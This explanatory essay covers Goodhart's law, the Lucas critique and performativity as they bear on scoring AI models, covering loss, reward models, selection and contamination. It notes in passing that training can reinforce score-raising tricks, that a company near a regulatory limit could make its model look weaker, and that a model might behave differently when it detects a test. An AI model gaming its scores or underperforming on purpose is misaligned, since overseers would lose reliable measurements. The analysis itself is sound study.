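# Can a reference standard stay ungameable once optimization pressure is aimed at it?

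## What is a reference standard, and what counts as gaming it?

A reference standard is a fixed text, a test or a body of human judgment that people use to score an AI system's output. A company might measure how well its model predicts a collection of code, how many exam questions it answers correctly, or how often human readers prefer its replies to another model's. People trust such standards partly because whoever produced them had another purpose, such as writing software or saying which replies they liked.

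Gaming a standard means changing the score, usually upward, without a matching change in the quality it is supposed to measure. This can happen unintentionally, because training that rewards high scores reinforces whatever produces them. Economists, psychologists and administrators encountered the problem in banks, schools and factories well before anyone encountered it in AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

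### Essays, grades and a machine

Suppose a school keeps twenty years of student essays, each with a grade from 0 to 100. The teachers did not know that anyone would later use their grades to train a machine. An engineer then builds a program that writes essays, and tries to judge its essays by estimating how those teachers would have graded them.

The teachers' judgment is the reference standard. The grade is the score, M, and the quality of the writing is the goal, G, which no instrument measures directly. The discrepancy is M minus G. Some of it is luck, such as a teacher being tired, and some is habit, such as a preference for long paragraphs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the same relation as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy. One of their examples is science, where institutions count citations because nobody can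 write a formula for being a good scientist.

Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion people draw from it about the goal. It depends on how the score is used as well as on the score itself. For example, teachers' grades may be good evidence of which pupils write well, but poor evidence of how well a program writes if its maker has studied what the teachers reward.

A standard has outside origin if people produced it before, or independently of, any attempt to score well on it. Outside origin is always relative to a particular attempt. The grades have it with respect to the program, but the pupils wrote for those grades, and some probably learned to please particular teachers. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) gives a purer case. The lender in its model starts with "clean" records from earlier borrowers, who faced no scoring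 formula and so had no reason to doctor their figures. Later borrowers face the formula, which gives them a reason to doctor theirs.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, describes a similar contrast in Chicago. The vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people in the region trusted the census and distrusted the voting figures. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

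### How developers train and score a language model

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats this stage as the source of the intelligence in modern AI, which other methods mostly harness. (Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT models.)

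Log-loss measures how good the predictions are. For a text of N words it is

log-loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of log-loss. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better on both measures.

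A model can score well on its own training text by memorizing it, so developers set aside some text, called held-out data, and never train on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses a current example, in which OpenAI scored 13 of its models on one fixed held-out set from the company's own code. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's scheme also covers this practice. Accuracy on the training sample is M, accuracy on unseen data from the same source is G, and the two diverge when the model overfits, meaning it learns the quirks of the sample.

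In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model produces an answer, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and that the pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

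A computer can check the answers to some tasks and assign the reward, but other tasks need human ratings, and people cannot rate millions of answers. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. In the school, the reward model would be a program that had learned from the files to predict a teacher's grade. Teachers can misjudge the writing, and the program adds a second source of error because it can mispredict the teachers' grades. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes the reward model as "an imperfect proxy of human intentions" and warns that optimizing too hard against it may impair the model being trained.

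### How pressure reaches a standard

Optimization pressure is how strongly training, selection or incentives push a score up or down. Training on the standard applies this pressure most directly. The engineer feeds the grades, or the reward model's predictions of them, into the program's training, and each small adjustment makes the program more likely to write high-scoring essays.

A standard also comes under pressure when nobody trains on it. The engineer might build fifty versions of the program, grade the output of each and keep the winner. Even though no version was trained on the grades, the winner is likely to write well and also to write the long paragraphs that teachers overrate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this kind of selection. They rank the candidates by M, discard all but a top fraction, and ask whether M still tracks G among those that remain. A company that carefully keeps a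 test out of its training data can still put a good deal of pressure on the test by consulting it before every release.

Rewards and limits, such as bonuses, contracts and regulations, affect a model only by giving people a reason to train or select for the score, or to interfere with how the test is run. Pachocki wants perplexity to inform safety standards that AI companies share. As Kaplan summarizes the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A company close to a limit could then have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is.

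### Three failures

Sometimes the score rises without progress toward the goal. In *Goodhart's Law*, Bloom and Nesov retell a Soviet story about a factory that officials graded on the number of shoes it made. The factory began making large numbers of tiny shoes, which were useless even though the count was accurate. In the school example, the program would learn to write long paragraphs.

Sometimes the standard itself changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user, where the recommendations change what the user prefers. The user and the system then change together, and a test on a fixed set of old preferences cannot detect this change. The school would have this problem if its teachers graded the program's essays all year and came to think that essays ought to sound that way. Performativity is the general name for the influence of a measure or prediction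 on what it measures or predicts.

Sometimes the answers to a test leak. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught children who were behind at school and were paid according to how much each child's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions from the final test. They pointed out that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, but this defense convinced few people. The corresponding problem in AI is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

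All three problems produce a misleadingly high score, so telling them apart requires different checks. If the answers have leaked, the score drops when the engineer asks new questions of the same kind. If the score has risen without progress toward the goal, it stays high on new questions, and only separate evidence about the goal shows that nothing has improved. If the standard has moved, a teacher who gave an essay 70 five years ago would give the same essay a different grade today.

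A text that nobody can edit passes the last of these checks automatically. For example, no training run can alter the words of a novel printed in 1950, and an unchanged model will get the same log-loss on it next year as this year. But a model can reproduce the novel from memory if it was in the training data, and whoever runs the test can still replace the novel with another one. A model can also get better at predicting a text by learning things about it that have little to do with the goal. If every file in a collection of code starts with the same copyright notice, predicting that notice perfectly lowers the loss without improving the model's programming.

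### Goodhart and Campbell

The best-known warning about this began as a joke in a footnote. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The regularity linked the amount of money people hold to their incomes and to interest rates. Goodhart had helped to estimate it for Britain in 1970, and it broke down within a couple of years, according to Goodhart's *Whither Now?* (1997). Similar relationships became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The worst breakdown almost always affected the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relationship for a narrower definition, which the Bank had not preferred, stayed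 stable.

This evidence is only suggestive. Britain had changed its banking rules in 1971, and Goodhart's explanation relies on the fierce competition for deposits that followed, while critics blamed lax monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of a short retrospective, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The retrospective contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more developed argument that people change their behavior when policy changes. Steele (1999) clarifies in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real rather than spurious correlations, ones that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

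Campbell made a similar point at about the same time, presenting a version of the 1976 paper in Hungary in May 1974. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's sentence has no equivalent of that last clause, which concerns damage to the goal as well as to the score. Campbell's evidence, which Campbell described as mostly anecdotal, includes police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed, which raised the solved-crime rate but made justice worse.

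### Losing some validity, or all of it

Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This suggests that a measure fails all at once. Campbell's sentence, with its "the more … the more", describes a gradual change, and Goodhart's 1975 wording includes the hedge "tend to", which the version in the 1997 memoir drops. The difference matters in practice because a score that has lost some validity may still be the best one available, while a worthless score should be dropped.

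El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the distinction exact by looking at the correlation between M and G among the top scorers. The correlation may shrink but stay positive. If it reaches zero, pushing the score higher is useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If it turns negative, pushing the score higher does harm, which they call the strong form. In their model, the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between M and G occur.

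Even in the useless case, the score can still identify good candidates, though it can't rank them against each other. In the paper's simplest example, the candidates' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy is usually small, with larger values steadily rarer (an exponential distribution). If the average discrepancy is 0.01, the paper's formulas imply that M carries no information about G among the top 1% of scorers. Yet those scorers have an average quality of about 0.99, compared with 0.5 for all candidates.

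Gamba and Hennesy reach a compatible result for borrowers who actively cheat. Their lender predicts repayment from a figure that borrowers can inflate at some cost. Once they do, the formula fitted to clean records becomes inaccurate, and re-estimating it on the inflated figures lowers the baseline, the weight on the figure, or both. But in the equilibrium where lender and borrowers have each adjusted to the other, the weight never falls to zero, provided the figure was informative to begin with. In one special case, every borrower inflates by the same fixed amount, the lender subtracts it, and the predictions are as good as if nobody had cheated. These theorems show that making a measure a target can distort it without making it useless, but they concern stylized borrowers, and an AI system in training can do many things to a score besides adding a constant. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's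 Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes the ways in which over-optimization goes wrong, usually counted as four.

Outside origin is a fact about the past, so optimization pressure can't change it. The teachers graded those essays without machines in mind. But pressure can undo the properties that made this fact worth knowing: the grades tracked the quality of the writing, nobody had tailored an essay to the program's advantage, the program had never seen the answers, and the same essay would earn the same grade next year. The question is which of these properties, if any, survive once somebody starts optimizing for the standard.

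## What does the Lucas critique predict when a measure becomes a target?

In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models to advise governments. They fitted a model to past data, then simulated what would happen if the government taxed, spent or managed money differently. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that such simulations give no useful information about the effects of a new policy, even if the model forecasts well. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is relevant to any score whose link to a goal was inferred from past data.

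Lucas's concern was that the true relationships change when policy changes, not that economists had estimated the old ones badly. More or cleaner data from before the change cannot solve this problem.

### The argument step by step

Lucas starts from standard practice, in which an economist describes the economy with an equation of this form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is whatever the government controls, ε is random shocks, and θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that people spend. The economist estimates θ from past data, puts a new policy in place of x and calculates the result. This works only if θ stays the same when x changes.

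But the numbers in θ summarize people's decisions about how much to save, when to buy a machine or what price to charge. Lucas assumes that people decide as well as they can in the situation they face. Most of these decisions depend on what people expect future prices, taxes and incomes to be, and those depend partly on government policy. When people learn that the policy has changed, they revise their expectations and their decisions, which changes θ. Lucas therefore writes θ as θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule. Holding θ fixed means assuming that people still expect the old policy after the new one has begun.

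The argument allows for people learning about an unannounced policy change only slowly, in which case Lucas says their response will be hard to predict. It also explains how a model can forecast well and still be useless for choosing policies. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, which keeps forecasts accurate while θ drifts. But the adjustments contain no information about what θ would be under an untried policy.

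The critique predicts that a relationship will change, and the change may make it stronger or weaker. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each one as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions switches it on and off, and a firm that expects to lose the credit next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. He calculated that switching it on would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implies. A more realistic treatment of delays would probably shrink that figure, but Lucas still thought the true effect might be several times the permanent-credit estimate.

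### Inflation and unemployment

The critique's most famous application is to inflation. Suppose that, with everything in percent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment here because firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products, and hire more people. Suppose also that inflation has varied around 2% for decades and everyone expects 2%. An economist studying the records will find that the formula unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation fits them perfectly. In years with 4% inflation, for example, unemployment was 4%.

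The government now decides to hold inflation at 4% to keep unemployment at 4%. This works until everyone expects 4% inflation. Then the term in parentheses is zero and unemployment returns to 5%, with inflation twice as high as before. If the economist refits the formula, the 6 becomes a 7. Getting unemployment back to 4% would now take 6% inflation, and that would work only until people expected 6%.

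Lucas's own version uses output instead of unemployment, and its slope can change too. Each seller sees the price of one product and has to guess how much of a surprise in that price is specific to the product and how much reflects the general price level. If τ² is the variance of the product-specific part of the price and σ² is the variance of the general price level, the seller's best guess is that a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the surprise is specific to the product, and the seller adjusts output in proportion to that part. If the two variances start out equal, the share is one half. If an erratic policy then triples the variance of the general price level, the share falls to one quarter, and a surprise of the same size changes output by half as much as before.

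### Why outside origin is not enough

The formula 6 − 0.5 × inflation is a reduced-form relationship. It describes how two quantities moved together under one policy, with people's expectations built into the 6. The equation that includes expected inflation is structural with respect to this change of policy, because its numbers stay the same when the government aims for 4%. It might not be structural with respect to other changes, since a policy that made prices more erratic could alter the 0.5, as in Lucas's version.

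In 1983, the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined this idea precisely and called it super exogeneity. A policy variable is super exogenous for the numbers that link it to an outcome if an economist can estimate those numbers without modeling how the government sets the variable, and if they don't change when the government sets it differently, within a stated class of changes. In the example, an economist can estimate the 6 and the 0.5 quite well from the old records. But the 6 changes when the government sets inflation differently, so inflation is not super exogenous.

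Nobody had tampered with those records. Firms and workers in the 2% years weren't trying to make inflation look useful to the government, so the data had outside origin with respect to the new policy, and the relationship in them was real. It still failed, because outside origin concerns only how the data were produced and doesn't guarantee super exogeneity, which requires the relationship to hold when somebody sets one of its terms in a new way. Data from a single policy can't show whether it will hold, whatever their origin.

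The school's essays have the same weakness. Suppose pupils with more to say wrote longer essays, so that in the files each extra paragraph accompanies a real gain of three points in quality. A program that adds paragraphs to raise its grade adds them without the ideas that used to come with them. Its score rises but its essays don't get better, even though no answers have leaked and the teachers' taste hasn't changed.

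Outside origin isn't necessary either. People who practice for a typing test only to pass it still learn to type faster, so the score remains linked to skill even though everyone is aiming at the score.

### How often the critique shows up in data

Economists rarely dispute the logic of the critique, but they have had trouble finding the effects it predicts. They usually look for a period when a government clearly changed how it set policy, and check whether the relationship they are studying changed too. If the relationship stayed the same, the critique did not apply in that case.

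Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and classified the evidence in each. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique and numerous studies that contradicted it. Their example was the demand for money in Britain, the kind of relationship whose breakdown had prompted Goodhart's remark. A later statistical review, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), traced the apparent support to badly specified models and to the way researchers had treated expectations, and found that the support disappeared without the questionable models.

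Tests may have missed the Lucas critique because they are too weak to detect it. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the central bank changed its money supply rule and the critique was true by construction, with effects large enough to matter. Lindé applied the usual super exogeneity test to the simulated data, and it could not reliably detect the critique in small samples. Decades of null results are therefore weaker evidence against the critique than they appear.

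In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (working paper 2002, journal article 2005), Rudebusch objected that Lindé's artificial economy did not behave much like the real one. Rudebusch ran a similar experiment with a model estimated on US data. The simulated central bank switched between rules that other researchers had estimated for the Federal Reserve's behavior before and after about 1980. By one of those estimates, the Fed had raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in the earlier period and by 1.53 points in the later one.

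Rudebusch simulated 30 years under each rule, repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules, and fitted a simple model in which output and inflation depend only on past values. Rudebusch then used a standard test to check for a break between the two halves of each sample. Across the combinations, the test typically detected a break in 6% of samples, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and the highest rate was about 16%. The coefficients had changed, as Lucas said they must, but usually by too little to matter much in practice. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

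Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a flaw in this test too. It assumes that the random errors around a relationship are equally large before and after the break. In their simulations, a firmer policy stabilized the economy and cut the variance of those errors by more than half for both output and inflation, which made the change in the coefficients harder to detect. The uncorrected test detected it in at most 10% of samples. Allowing for the smaller errors raised the detection rate about fivefold, although the test remained weak for output. With the same correction, Lubik and Surico found the effect the critique predicts in US data.

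Part of this disagreement comes from the policies each side simulated. Some of the estimated early rules responded so weakly to inflation that Rudebusch's model had no stable solution, so Rudebusch strengthened their response before running the experiment. Lubik and Surico kept a weak early response, so they studied a more drastic policy change. When they tried a milder change, between two policies that both responded firmly to inflation, correcting the test made less difference.

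The most reasonable reading is that the critique is a matter of degree. Relationships shift a lot when the policy change is large and people respond strongly to it, and otherwise they may hardly move. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who consults a standard occasionally, but much less so for anyone who trains on it, because training can push a score well beyond the range where it was first observed. Rudebusch similarly warns central banks that a model that stayed stable through past policy shifts may be unsuitable for studying shifts outside that experience. A model can also be called structural without being so, and Rudebusch points out that several models built to meet Lucas's objection later failed stability tests.

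### Correcting for manipulation in advance

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how θ depends on the policy rule, instead of treating θ as fixed. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, do something similar for prediction formulas. As in Gamba and Hennessy's model of lending, the formula comes from clean data, and people later manipulate their figures at a cost. But here the statistician corrects the formula before anyone responds to it.

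Suppose that a lender's formula gives weight β to some figure, such as reported savings, and that a borrower can inflate the figure by an amount m. This raises the borrower's score by βm. Suppose also that the manipulation costs the borrower (c/2)m², so that small exaggerations are cheap and large ones are increasingly expensive. If a point of score is worth one unit of money, the borrower's net gain is

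βm − (c/2)m²

The gain is greatest when one more unit of manipulation would add as much to the cost as to the score, so β = cm and m = β/c. This inflates the score by β × β/c = β²/c without making the borrower more likely to repay.

With β = 2 and c = 4, every borrower inflates the figure by half a unit and the score by one point. If the lender doubles the weight to 4, borrowers inflate the figure by a full unit and the score by four points. The error quadruples because borrowers manipulate twice as much and each unit counts twice as much. If the lender could instead split the original weight of 2 equally between two figures that are equally informative and equally hard to fake, each would add a quarter of a point, and the total error would fall from one point to half a point.

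Ridge regression, which statisticians usually use to reduce overfitting, also limits this problem. It fits a formula while penalizing the sum of its squared weights. Hennessy and Goodhart show that, when costs are quadratic as in the example, the error from manipulation is proportional to that sum. The lasso, a related technique, penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. It suits the extreme case in which cheating is almost free up to some limit and prohibitively expensive beyond it, so that everyone cheats up to the limit whatever the weight.

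Cross-validation, the standard check for such formulas, tests them on held-out records. It doesn't detect the error because those records come from the same honest people as the rest. Held-out data in AI have the same limitation if people produced all of them before the optimization pressure began. They can show that a relationship held more widely in the past, but not that it will hold once someone exploits it.

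Hennessy and Goodhart's manipulation-proof method tests many candidate formulas. For each one, the statistician calculates how much every person in the clean records would have inflated each figure under that formula, and alters the records accordingly. The statistician then keeps the formula that best predicts the true outcomes from its altered records. In the example, everyone's score would rise by one point, so the best formula keeps the weight of 2 and subtracts one point from every prediction. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate a figure, people with large figures add more, and the method lowers the weights instead.

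The corrected predictions are accurate, but the cheating continues. Each borrower in the example still spends half a unit of money, (4/2) × 0.5², on inflating a figure that the lender has already discounted, because anyone who stopped would look less creditworthy than they are. Hennessy and Goodhart find that statisticians who ignore these costs choose formulas that cause too much manipulation, and that averaging several models reduces the manipulation significantly.

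The method works only if the lender knows c, which measures how hard it is for borrowers to inflate the figure. If the lender thinks c is 4 when it is really 1, borrowers inflate the figure by two units and the score by four points, but the lender subtracts only one point. If some borrowers can cheat more easily than others and the lender can't tell which, no single correction works for everyone, and both the average score and the ranking of borrowers are wrong. The lender could instead keep refitting the formula as borrowers respond, but whether the formula would ever stop changing is a separate mathematical problem.

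Borrowers also need to know the weights, or they won't respond as the lender calculates. Lucas similarly concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". So although keeping a score's formula secret may reduce gaming, it also makes any remaining gaming harder to predict.

### Training has no expectations

Lucas's argument depends on what people expect, so it may seem irrelevant to gradient descent, the usual procedure for training AI models, which does not involve expectations. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the score, then adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that improves it. Rudebusch's work appears to support the objection. In the version of the economic model where people look only backward, the coefficients don't depend on the central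 bank's rule, and Rudebusch writes that "the Lucas critique will not apply".

However, the rule doesn't affect the backward-looking people in that model because it plays no part in their decisions. Lucas needed expectations to explain how a policy rule influences behavior, but in training the scoring rule influences behavior directly, because it determines every adjustment. The rest of his argument still works if we replace "people do what is best given the policy they expect" with "training keeps whatever raises the score". The trained model's behavior depends on the scoring rule, so a link between behavior and quality that arose under a different process may not hold in training.

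Hennessy and Goodhart's example shows that manipulation depends little on foresight. Suppose a program starts with no manipulation, m = 0, and each training step changes m by one tenth of β − cm, the rate at which the net gain rises with m. With β = 2 and c = 4, m goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and approaches 0.5, which is the amount a borrower would choose after calculating which m maximizes the net gain.

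Choosing once from a fixed pool of finished programs is a less obvious case, but it doesn't change what a given score means, so it isn't the failure that Lucas described. Suppose that the engineer's fifty programs vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, that the teachers' tendency to overrate them varies with a standard deviation of 5, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. On average, the winner will score about 25 points above the mean, of which 20 points are quality and 5 are overrating. Anyone who takes the score at face value will therefore overestimate the winner's quality. But each extra point of score corresponds to an average of 0.8 points of quality both before and after the selection, so an engineer who knew that figure would predict the winner's quality correctly on average.

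The meaning of a score does change if the engineer repeatedly builds the next fifty programs from the winner. Suppose quality becomes hard to improve, so the quality of new versions has a standard deviation of only 2 points, while the overrating still has one of 5. Each extra point of score then corresponds to 4/29, or about 0.14, points of quality. An engineer who still relied on 0.8 would overestimate progress nearly sixfold, even though no program anticipated anything. So selection alone is enough for Lucas's conclusion if it acts repeatedly on new variation, as it does in training.

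Accounts of Goodhart's law from AI safety research tend not to require that the thing being measured have expectations. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a forum post, describes a failure in which someone changes one variable to move another, relying on a past correlation, and the result falls short. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, treat causality as a central question for any formal version of the law. The school example shows why it might be, since extra paragraphs once accompanied good ideas but did not cause them.

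Gradient descent's lack of expectations does affect timing. People can respond to a rule as soon as they hear of it, even before it takes effect. Lucas mentions an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. People expect their incomes to recover, so they cut their spending by less than their income falls, and the share of after-tax income that they spend jumps at once. Gradient descent responds only to scores it has already received, so an engineer can stop training partway and look for separate evidence of quality. Companies are more like the people in Lucas's example, because if they expect a regulator to limit some score, they can start preparing before the limit exists. A model that behaved differently whenever it detected a test would also be harder to check partway through training.

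The manipulation cost, c, is a bigger obstacle to applying Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy to AI. A borrower who falsifies accounts spends effort and risks prosecution, and a lender can at least try to estimate both. In training, the equivalent of c is whatever makes a trick hard to find or lowers the score when the model uses it, such as a penalty for long essays. If nothing does either, c is zero, β/c has no finite value, and the manipulation grows until something else limits it. A developer could penalize each known trick and correct for the manipulation that remains, but training can also reinforce tricks that nobody has thought of, and the developer can't estimate c for those.

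## When does a measure change the thing it measures?

A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, because depositors who believe the forecast rush to withdraw their money. A weather forecast has no such effect on the weather. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called forecasts like the first self-fulfilling prophecies, using a bank run of 1932 as an example. The broader term, performativity, also covers forecasts that prevent what they predict and rankings that change the institutions they rank.

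The borrowers in Hennessy and Goodhart's model inflated a figure without changing their chance of repaying. But a credit score can itself change that chance. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The score has altered the outcome it was supposed to predict, even though nobody has falsified anything.

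### Morgenstern's objection to forecasting

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarizes his argument. If a forecast has enough authority and reach, people act on it, and their actions change the economy it described. For example, a government that believes a forecast of recession may raise its spending and so prevent the recession. Morgenstern thought this was fatal to economic forecasting because "every forecast must become true, otherwise it is entirely worthless" (quoted in Lenel, Köster and Fritsche's *Introduction* to a volume on the history of economic forecasting).

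Morgenstern argued that a forecaster who tries to allow for people's reactions in advance faces an endless chain of reasoning. In his example, Sherlock Holmes is escaping from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, in which case Holmes should stay on until Dover, and so on. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory had poor prospects as a tool for prediction.

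The story shows that a chain of reactions can go on forever, but some chains settle. Whether a published forecast can come true depends on how strongly and how smoothly people react to it.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices, and Simon studied elections. They distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them secret.

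Suppose a candidate would win 62% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. When a forecast appears, the candidate loses half a point for every point by which it exceeds 50%, because some supporters think the race is won and stay at home. (Below 50%, the candidate gains in the same way.) If p is the forecast and R(p) is the result it produces, then

R(p) = 62 − 0.5 × (p − 50)

If a pollster publishes a private prediction that a candidate will get 62% of the vote, the prediction will be wrong because the candidate will get 56%. If the pollster publishes 56% instead, the candidate will get 59%. If the pollster publishes 58%, the candidate will get 58%.

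The proof that such a number exists doesn't depend on this formula. The gap between the result and the forecast is R(p) − p. If the forecast is 0%, the result can't be lower, so the gap is zero or positive. If the forecast is 100%, the result can't be higher, so the gap is zero or negative. If R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, the gap can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so it is zero for at least one forecast. For that forecast, R(p) = p and the forecast comes true. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

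If the reaction to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster announces the probability of a large outbreak. If the announced probability is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there is no outbreak. Otherwise the government does nothing and the outbreak happens. Every announcement is wrong, because the reaction jumps at one half.

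The cosmologist John Barrow, in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, objected that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete systems such as choices. He is strictly right, because a vote share moves in steps of one voter. How much this matters depends on the voters. If they react at many different forecast levels, the steps are tiny and some forecast will be almost exactly right. If most of them react at the same level, as the government does in the Covid example, there may be no forecast that comes close. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) raised a different difficulty for economies with uncertainty. Unless the public prediction uses a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in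 most self-defeating cases.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that forecasters may never learn this. The pollster above needed to know that each point in the forecast would lower the result by half a point.

More than one forecast may also be correct. Palacio-Vera considers people who do whatever they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone believes a forecast that nobody will withdraw money, nobody does, and a forecast that everyone will withdraw comes true in the same way. Either forecast can be correct for the same bank with the same assets, so a correct forecast shows very little about whether the bank was sound.

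### Option prices before and after 1987

*An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's fullest study of a formula that seems to have changed a market. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, within a certain period. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and the economist Robert C. Merton published a theory of what an option should cost. Every input to their formula can be looked up except volatility, which measures how much the share's price will fluctuate.

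An options exchange opened in Chicago in the same year, and its early prices often differed substantially from the formula's. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the floor. They sold options that were priced above the sheet and bought those priced below it, which pushed prices toward the formula's. Trading also became cheaper and borrowing easier, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. By the mid-1980s the formula fitted very well. One test compares the volatility implied by the market prices of options on the same share that differ only in their exercise price. If the formula is right, the implied volatilities should all be equal, and they nearly were.

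On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20%. From then on, options that protect their owners against a large fall cost more than the formula implies for a single level of volatility. MacKenzie suspected that option theory had contributed to its own failure. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a technique derived from the theory that involves selling as prices fall, and their sales may have deepened the crash.

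MacKenzie distinguished several kinds of performativity by how much difference a theory makes. In generic performativity, people in a market merely use some part of economics. In effective performativity, using it changes what happens. The strongest kind, which MacKenzie named Barnesian after the sociologist Barry Barnes, makes the market more like the theory, as the price sheets did. Counterperformativity makes the market less like the theory, as portfolio insurance may have done.

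It is hard to say how much of the early convergence was Barnesian. Prices in a new market might have become more sensible anyway, and the formula could have fitted them well because it was a good theory. But traders demonstrably used the sheets to decide what to buy and sell, so the close fit of the 1980s was weaker evidence for the theory than it looked. The formula had outside origin for these traders, since its inventors derived it before anyone in Chicago used it, but the prices still came to depend on it.

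### Law school rankings

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on interviews with deans, professors and administrators to describe how law schools responded to their rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Some schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high admission test scores, because the ranking counted those scores. Schools also spent heavily on brochures for the academics, lawyers and judges whose opinions of each school made up 40% of its ranking score.

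Some law schools gamed the ranking by moving students with low test scores into part-time programs, which it did not count at the time, or by giving temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. But much of the ranking's effect did not depend on gaming. Few people know much about more than a handful of law schools, so some respondents to the opinion survey relied on the previous year's ranking. Strong applicants chose the higher-ranked of two similar schools, which made its next class stronger. In both cases, a small and perhaps accidental difference in one year's ranking later became larger and more genuine.

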